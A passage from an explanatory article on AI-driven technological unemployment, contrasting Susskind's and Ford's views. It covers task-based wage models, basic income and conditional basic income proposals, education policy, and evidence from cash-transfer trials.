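Here A(i) is the productivity of a worker relative to a machine at task i, K is the stock of advanced machines and L is the number of workers. Both sides of the equation equal the wage divided by the rental price of a machine. The left side does because, if a worker is twice as productive as a machine at the cut-off task, a firm is indifferent between them only if the worker also costs twice as much. The right side does because consumers spend the same on every good, so the total incomes of workers and machines are proportional to the shares of tasks they do, 1 − i and i. Dividing each group's income by its number gives the wage and the rental price.

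Suppose A(i) = 0.5 + i and there is one machine per worker. At i = 0.5 both sides equal 1, so machines do half of the contested tasks and the wage equals the rental price of a machine. If machines then become twice as productive at every task, A(i) halves to 0.25 + 0.5i, and the two sides are equal at i ≈ 0.64. The wage falls by 43 percent relative to the rental price of a machine, to about 0.57 times that price.

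Workers may be no poorer in absolute terms, since the economy now produces more. Whether they are depends on how much of total income goes to the owners of traditional capital, which is assumed to be half in the table.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contested tasks done by machines | 50% | 64% |
| Wage relative to a machine's rental price | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Labor's share of total income | 25% | 18% |
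| Total output (before = 100) | 100 | 122 |
| Real wage (before = 100) | 100 | 88 |

If traditional capital received almost none of the income, the same improvement in machines would raise real wages by about 8 percent.

In the long-run version, machines keep improving and people invest part of their income in more of them. The cut-off moves toward 1, and the economy settles only when machines do every contested task. Wages fall to zero because no firm will pay a worker more than a machine would cost for the same task, and that cost keeps falling. All income then goes to the owners of capital. Goods do not become cheaper at the same rate, because making them also takes traditional capital, which is scarce and earns more and more.

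Susskind calls the outcome "remorselessly pessimistic", but it follows from strong assumptions. In the model, the capital that replaces labor accumulates while the stock of traditional capital never grows. Machines get better at every task, and none is permanently beyond them. Firms never invent new tasks for people. Susskind also notes that his simulation of the path to zero wages does not work for every choice of parameters. The model is best read as a proof that lasting technological unemployment is possible in a standard kind of economic theory, not as a guide to when it might happen or how likely it is.

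### When wages must rise

In the same year, Caselli and Manning (2017), two economists at the London School of Economics, reached a much more optimistic result in *Robot Arithmetic*. They compare two economies that differ only in that one has better technology. They show that the average real wage is higher in the more advanced economy unless investment goods, such as machines, have become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data suggest that investment goods have become cheaper. If workers can also move freely between occupations, every kind of worker gains.

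The extra output has to go to someone. If the interest rate stays the same and firms can build more machines whenever machines are profitable, competition keeps the owners' return on each machine from rising. Labor is the one input that firms cannot produce more of, so the remaining gain goes to workers. This means workers gain on average, but Caselli and Manning say that most could lose, and that some could find no demand for their labor even at a wage of zero.

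Caselli and Manning's proof also requires that doubling labor, materials and machines doubles output. Output less than doubles in Susskind's model, because every good needs traditional capital, which stays fixed. Caselli and Manning discuss a similar exception, in which robots require a rare mineral and its owners, instead of workers, might collect the gains. Traditional capital has the same role in Susskind's model. The assumption that it stays fixed suits land or scarce raw materials better than ovens, which firms can build more of.

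This does not settle the disagreement, because Caselli and Manning compare economies in which technology has stopped changing, while in Susskind's model machines improve forever. They also accept that their result changes if firms can build robots that are as good as people at everything, since labor is then no longer scarce. In that case they expect both wages and the prices of all goods to fall to zero, which they call "total abundance". They add that the economy could not get there instantly and that their method cannot describe the transition, the period that would matter most to people who live on wages.

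### What would be left if machines did everything better

In 2025 Susskind asked what paid work would remain in this extreme case, where machines are more productive than people at every economically useful task. He concluded that some work would remain for three reasons, but that each reason might not hold.

One reason people might keep some tasks is comparative advantage. Whoever gives up the least by doing a task has a comparative advantage in it, even if someone else does every task better. Susskind's example is the footballer Lionel Messi, who should not take up knitting even if he is the world's fastest knitter, because he would give up too much income from football. In the same way, it can be efficient to leave some tasks to people so that machines are free for other tasks.

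Comparative advantage can keep people in work without keeping their wages up. Suppose a machine can draft 100 contracts or clean 10 rooms in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or clean one room. Using the machine to clean a room means ten fewer contracts, while using the person means only one fewer, so people should do the cleaning. But if an hour of machine time costs $1, the machine can clean a room for 10 cents, and a person can't charge more. If machines are so scarce that an hour costs $1,000, the person can earn up to $100. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees a living only if machines stay scarce or people remain close enough to them in ability. Susskind leaves open whether people will be able to earn a living this way, because economists have built models with both outcomes.

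People may also want a person to make or do some things. Chess became more popular after computers surpassed the best players, because spectators enjoy watching people test their limits. Buyers pay extra for a hand-tailored suit, and a dying patient may want company from someone who can feel sympathy, not just recognize distress. Susskind thinks such preferences are real but not absolute. Few people would insist on a human doctor if a machine were far more accurate, and some may come to prefer art made by AI.

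Finally, people may believe that a human ought to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a criminal or firing a weapon, regardless of their preferences as consumers. This limit is the most durable if the belief does not depend on results. If results matter at all, Susskind argues, sufficiently better results from a machine will eventually outweigh the objection. Even a firm moral rule requiring human judges would preserve only as many jobs as the caseload requires.

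### Frictional unemployment now, structural unemployment perhaps later

In *Work, Out of Reach*, a February 2026 lecture, Susskind argues that the main problem for now and in the medium run is frictional technological unemployment, in which there are enough jobs but people cannot or will not take them. They may lack the skills, live in the wrong place, or stay out of work to protect their identity. Susskind considers this last cause the least studied and perhaps the most important. His 2021 chapter gives the example of American men who have lost factory jobs and may refuse work that they associate with women, such as nursing and kindergarten teaching, where about 92 percent of American workers were women.

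Structural technological unemployment occurs when there are not enough jobs for everyone who wants one, even if people retrain, move and accept any available work. In April 2026, Susskind described this as possible but not inevitable. He takes it more seriously because the heads of the leading AI companies say they will build systems that outperform people at every cognitive task within a decade. He notes that they have a financial interest in saying so, but he is impressed by the money and talent they have attracted and the progress they have made.

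Susskind expects the change, if it comes, to be a gradual "withering" of demand. It may not appear first in the unemployment rate, because pay and job security could get worse while most people still have jobs, until some find that working is no longer worthwhile. Low unemployment in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against the structural scenario. Falling pay among people who had already retrained and moved would be better evidence for it, because a lack of skills or a bad location could not explain their losses.

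## What Ford and Susskind want the state to do

If demand for human work declines, Susskind expects four problems. The most obvious is inequality. Most people live on what they earn, so an economy could get richer while many people got nothing. People without jobs would also need another way to contribute to society, and to be seen contributing. The companies that own the technology could gain too much political power. And some people would lose a source of meaning. Susskind lists all four problems in the lecture *Education* (May 2026), but listed only inequality, power and meaning in a January 2020 lecture.

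Ford focuses on distribution. In O'Brien's *Martin Ford, on the robots coming for your job* (2015), he says people have to meet their basic needs before they can worry about fulfillment.

### Ford's basic income

In 2015 Ford proposed a guaranteed income that people could survive on, but "not something so generous that they just sit around", he said in the World Economic Forum's *The radical solution to robots taking our jobs*. His example in *Rise of the Robots* is $10,000 a year per adult. He estimated that this would cost about $2 trillion a year, excluding most pensioners, and thought that cutting existing antipoverty programs could cover up to half of it. The payment was below the official 2015 poverty line of $11,770 for a person living alone.

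The United States now has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $10,000 a year would cost $2.7 trillion, roughly what the federal government collects in individual income tax. Prices have risen by about 40 percent since 2015, so a payment with the same purchasing power as $10,000 then would be about $14,000 and would cost $3.8 trillion.

These gross figures exaggerate the burden, because many people would pay for their own basic income through higher taxes. Suppose three adults earn nothing, $50,000 and $100,000, and each receives $10,000. A 20 percent tax on earnings raises the necessary $30,000. The first person gains $10,000, the second breaks even and the third loses $10,000, so only $10,000 moves from one person to another. But the tax also takes 20 cents of every extra dollar the two earners make, on top of the taxes they already pay.

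Ford's plan to replace existing programs could also leave some people worse off, such as disabled people or single parents, who may already receive more than $10,000 in aid. McGahey, in *Robots, Universal Basic Income, and the Welfare State*, warns that supporters of a UBI could end up allied with libertarians who want to replace public services with cash and then spend less. He notes that Ford would start at a "relatively low level". A low starting level makes the plan cheaper, but it also makes abolishing other support riskier.

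Ford wants a basic income partly to keep up consumer demand and partly because he thinks people take more risks when they have a safety net. He would also pay more to people who complete their education. In Afflictor's *When You Have A Safety Net In Place*, he worries that teenagers would otherwise drop out of high school because they would get the same income. He doesn't think education will protect most people from automation, so he may value it for other reasons. EEDesignIt reports that he has also suggested extra payments for volunteering in the community.

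Ford still favored a basic income with incentives in *Rule of the Robots*, and he discussed a UBI as a possible solution on a podcast in June 2026. He does not want to pay for it by taxing robots. Ford (2017) argues in *Is the robot tax supported by Bill Gates a good idea* that it is hard to say what counts as a robot, and that governments should not slow automation.

### Susskind's Big State

Susskind also wants the state to share out income and to do several other jobs. He calls this the Big State, but he does not mean central planning, which he thinks was discredited in the twentieth century. Markets would still determine what gets produced.

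In his book, Susskind says the Big State would tax workers whose skills remain valuable, owners of capital, and large companies. Capital is the hardest of these to tax, because companies can move profits to countries with lower rates. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent, but in January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from its main provisions. Governments can still tax land, which cannot be moved, or consumption, which happens where customers live. A consumption tax also falls on people who live on a basic income, so that income would have to be higher to compensate them.

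In *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, Mureithi (2026) describes another proposal, an "automation dividend" funded by taxing part of the productivity gains from AI. This tax has the same weakness as a robot tax, because nobody can measure how much of a firm's output is due to AI. A tax on all profits would be simpler.

The state could also own some of the capital itself. Susskind compares this with public education, which spreads valuable skills beyond a privileged few. A citizens' wealth fund would do the same for shares and other assets by holding them on the public's behalf. In an interview with Fitch for a *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, he cites the state funds of Norway and Alaska as precedents. Alaska's fund pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025.

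Such a fund is attractive because its income grows if more of the economy's income goes to capital. But to pay every American adult $10,000 a year at a 4 percent annual return, it would need about $68 trillion, close to the value of all listed American companies at the end of 2025. A fund could supplement taxes fairly soon, but it could replace them only after decades of saving or an extraordinary rise in the value of its shares.

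Susskind expects workers to lose bargaining power as employers need them less, and he wants the state to make up for some of the loss. *A brave new workless world* (strategy+business, 2020) gives the examples of laws that shorten hours and raise wages. Such laws could help people in jobs that machines do badly, but in other jobs higher wages would give employers another reason to automate. McGahey thinks the main problem is already the bargaining power that workers have lost over several decades, and that the debate about a UBI should focus on it.

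Susskind worries more about technology companies' effects on elections, public debate and liberty than about their prices and profits. Competition law was not designed to assess this political power. In *Book Interview*, Carlsson-Szlezak (2020) asked him about his proposed "political power oversight authority". Susskind wants it to be independent of both the companies and the state, because a government that took over Facebook or Google could abuse the same power. He has not explained how such a body would enforce its decisions. Only a state can give it the power to fine a company or demand its records, and Carlsson-Szlezak pointed out that the companies already have considerable influence over the state.

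The Big State would also have leisure policies, to help people find meaning outside paid work. Susskind doubts that meaning depends on work as much as people assume. Many workers get little sense of purpose from their jobs, and Sparta banned its citizens from productive work. He points out that Britain already shapes people's free time by keeping major museums free and teaching children to swim. He even counts state pensions as a leisure policy, since they support leisure at the end of life.

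Many liberals would object that the state should not tell people how to live well. This objection is weak against free museums, because nobody has to visit them. It is much stronger against Susskind's alternative to a UBI, under which people's income would depend on spending their time in approved ways.

### Who belongs, and what they must do

Susskind thinks a UBI would solve the problem of distribution but not that of contribution. He thinks social solidarity depends on a sense that everyone who can contribute does, by working and paying taxes or at least by looking for a job. He cites the philosopher Jon Elster's objection that it violates a widely shared idea of justice for people who could work to live off other people's labor. So he proposes a conditional basic income (CBI), which people would earn by doing things their community values.

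| | Standard UBI | Ford's basic income | Susskind's CBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets it | Everyone | Every adult | Members of a community |
| What they must do | Nothing | Nothing for the minimum; education or volunteering could earn more | Contribute in a way the community values, if they have no paid work |
| What it is meant to solve | Distribution | Distribution, with some incentives | Distribution and contribution |

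A CBI requires an explicit decision about who belongs. A UBI raises the same question, but it can be easy to miss behind the word "universal", for example when a country must decide whether recent immigrants qualify. In his book, Susskind describes bitter disputes over membership in Native American tribes that share casino revenue. The people left out may be the ones who need help most. Hanson complained in 2015 that Ford's plan would help only the American poor. Mureithi makes a related point about Kenya, India, Nigeria and the Philippines, where AI threatens many jobs in outsourced customer service.

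Elster's objection is less persuasive in the world Susskind is preparing for. If machines produce most of the income, people who receive a payment live mainly off capital rather than other people's labor. Heirs already live this way, and no one requires them to volunteer. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs has long argued that everyone is entitled to a share of the wealth society has inherited, including people who would rather surf than work.

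But Susskind's claim is partly about what voters will accept, and people who still work may resent paying for those who don't. Alaska's dividend has been popular for over 40 years without any duty to contribute, perhaps because residents see it as their share of the state's oil wealth. This suggests people may accept an unconditional payment more readily when a citizens' wealth fund pays for it than when taxes on wages do. The dividend is far too small to live on, though, so it lets few Alaskans stop working.

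Susskind leaves it to each community to decide what counts as a contribution. His suggestions include art, political activity, education, housework and caring for others, although strategy+business notes that he finds it hard to be exact. To show that people already do valuable unpaid work, he cites the 15 million people who regularly volunteer in Britain and an estimate that their work is worth £50 billion a year. That comes to about £3,300 per volunteer, which is too little to live on. A conditional basic income (CBI) that people could live on would therefore either require far more hours than most volunteers now give or pay people much more than the estimated value of their work.

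Ireland has tried something similar on a small scale. In 2022 it began paying 2,000 artists €325 a week, and in 2025 the government decided to continue the program. Applicants had to show that they were practicing artists, for example through income from their art or membership in a professional body. Officials can check this for a few thousand artists, but checking whether millions of people look after their relatives properly would be much harder and more intrusive.

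Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton raised this problem in *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income* (2007), a critique of the economist Anthony Atkinson's similar proposal. If almost any activity counts, nearly everyone qualifies and the checks are a waste of money. Strictly applying a narrow definition, however, requires a large bureaucracy and will wrongly exclude some people. A CBI with very loose conditions would be close to a UBI, though it might still be easier to defend politically.

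Critics can also call a CBI workfare, a system that makes people work for their benefits. Susskind answers that ordinary workfare tries to push people into jobs, while a CBI is for a time when there are too few jobs. The purposes differ, but in both systems a person who refuses an assigned task can lose the money they need for food and rent. Carlsson-Szlezak objected that volunteers choose what to do, whereas the community would impose a CBI's duties. Susskind accepted that people without jobs could not spend all their time as they liked, and that the community would claim part of it. People doing care work for their CBI might also replace paid carers, whose jobs are among the hardest to automate. Ford's version avoids most of these problems because nobody loses the minimum payment.

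### Education first

Susskind does not think the time has come for either a universal or a conditional basic income. For now, he expects there to be enough jobs but too few people able to do them, so he sees education as the best response. Ford is more pessimistic about what training can do.

Susskind has become less confident about what to teach. In 2020 he told Carlsson-Szlezak that, if he had to choose, he would advise young people to learn to build and operate the new machines rather than compete with them. In May 2026 he called the idea of future-proof skills an illusion. His main example is coding, which England made compulsory in 2014 for children from age five. By January 2026, he says, Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code had written 90 percent of its own code.

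He would therefore prepare people for uncertainty. He thinks schools should make sure children master reading, mathematics and critical thinking, which any later skill will depend on, and spend about a third of their time teaching students to use AI effectively and critically. A major theme of his new book, *What Should My Children Do?*, which he announced for 2026, is how to do both without letting AI weaken the basic skills.

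Susskind also wants AI to act as a personal tutor. He cites research from the 1980s in which the average student with a tutor did better than 98 percent of students in an ordinary class. Later studies have found much smaller gains. A 2020 review by Andre Nickow and colleagues found that tutoring would, on average, put a typical student ahead of about 64 percent of the class, which is still a large gain for education.

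Finally, governments should spend more on adult education. By Susskind's figures, American states spend about $18,000 a year on each schoolchild's education but only about $10 on the average adult's.

Even much better education only helps people who lack skills. It does not help those who live far from the available jobs, or a former factory worker who is unwilling to take a job he considers unsuitable for a man. If there are too few jobs, training may affect who gets them without increasing their number.

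### What basic income trials can and cannot show

The oldest objection to a basic income is that people would stop working. Supporters answer that existing benefits can discourage work more. As Education Week (2016) explains, means-tested support ends when people find paid work. If someone on $10,000 of benefits takes a job that pays $15,000 and loses all the benefits, she is only $5,000 better off. With a basic income she would keep both, minus tax. But a basic income makes it easier to afford working less, so the overall effect on work is an empirical question.

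OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's Sam Altman helped to fund, ran one of the largest American trials of monthly cash payments from late 2020 to 2023. It randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 to receive $50 a month. All the participants had low incomes, were aged 21 to 40 at the start and lived in Texas or Illinois.

In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours less per week than the comparison group. The share who were working or looking for work was 2 percentage points lower. Their income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower, or 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount.

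Most people kept working, as Ford had predicted. But recipients mainly used the extra time for leisure, and they did not find better jobs. They became more interested in starting a business, but the number who did so showed no clear overall increase, so the results give little support to Ford's argument about risk-taking.

In a German trial, 122 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021. The researchers reported in 2025 that recipients worked about 40 hours a week, as much as the comparison group. With so few recipients, the researchers could easily have missed a reduction as small as the American one.

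Payments in poor countries can even increase work. Khosla (2016), in *Book Review*, describes two trials in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh in which more adults combined farming with a small business. The grants were worth 30 percent of what a family at the poverty line spent in a month. Khosla cautions that the results may not apply to other parts of India. They are even weaker evidence about Americans, who are less likely to need a small grant to buy seeds or escape a moneylender.

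None of these trials can show what a basic income would do if jobs were scarce. Recipients knew the money would stop, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs, so a permanent payment might reduce work more. The trials also didn't raise taxes to fund payments to the whole population. But a drop in hours would matter less in an economy with too little work, because anyone who left a job would free it for someone who wanted it. Nor can a trial show whether people would stay healthy and content for decades without a job to return to, or whether taxpayers would keep supporting them.

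Governments have shown some interest in UBI. In January 2026 the British investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the *Financial Times* that the country might need some form of it to cushion the loss of jobs to AI, though this was not government policy. The Marshall Islands had already begun paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter from a national trust fund in November 2025, but it did so because of the cost of living and emigration, not AI.
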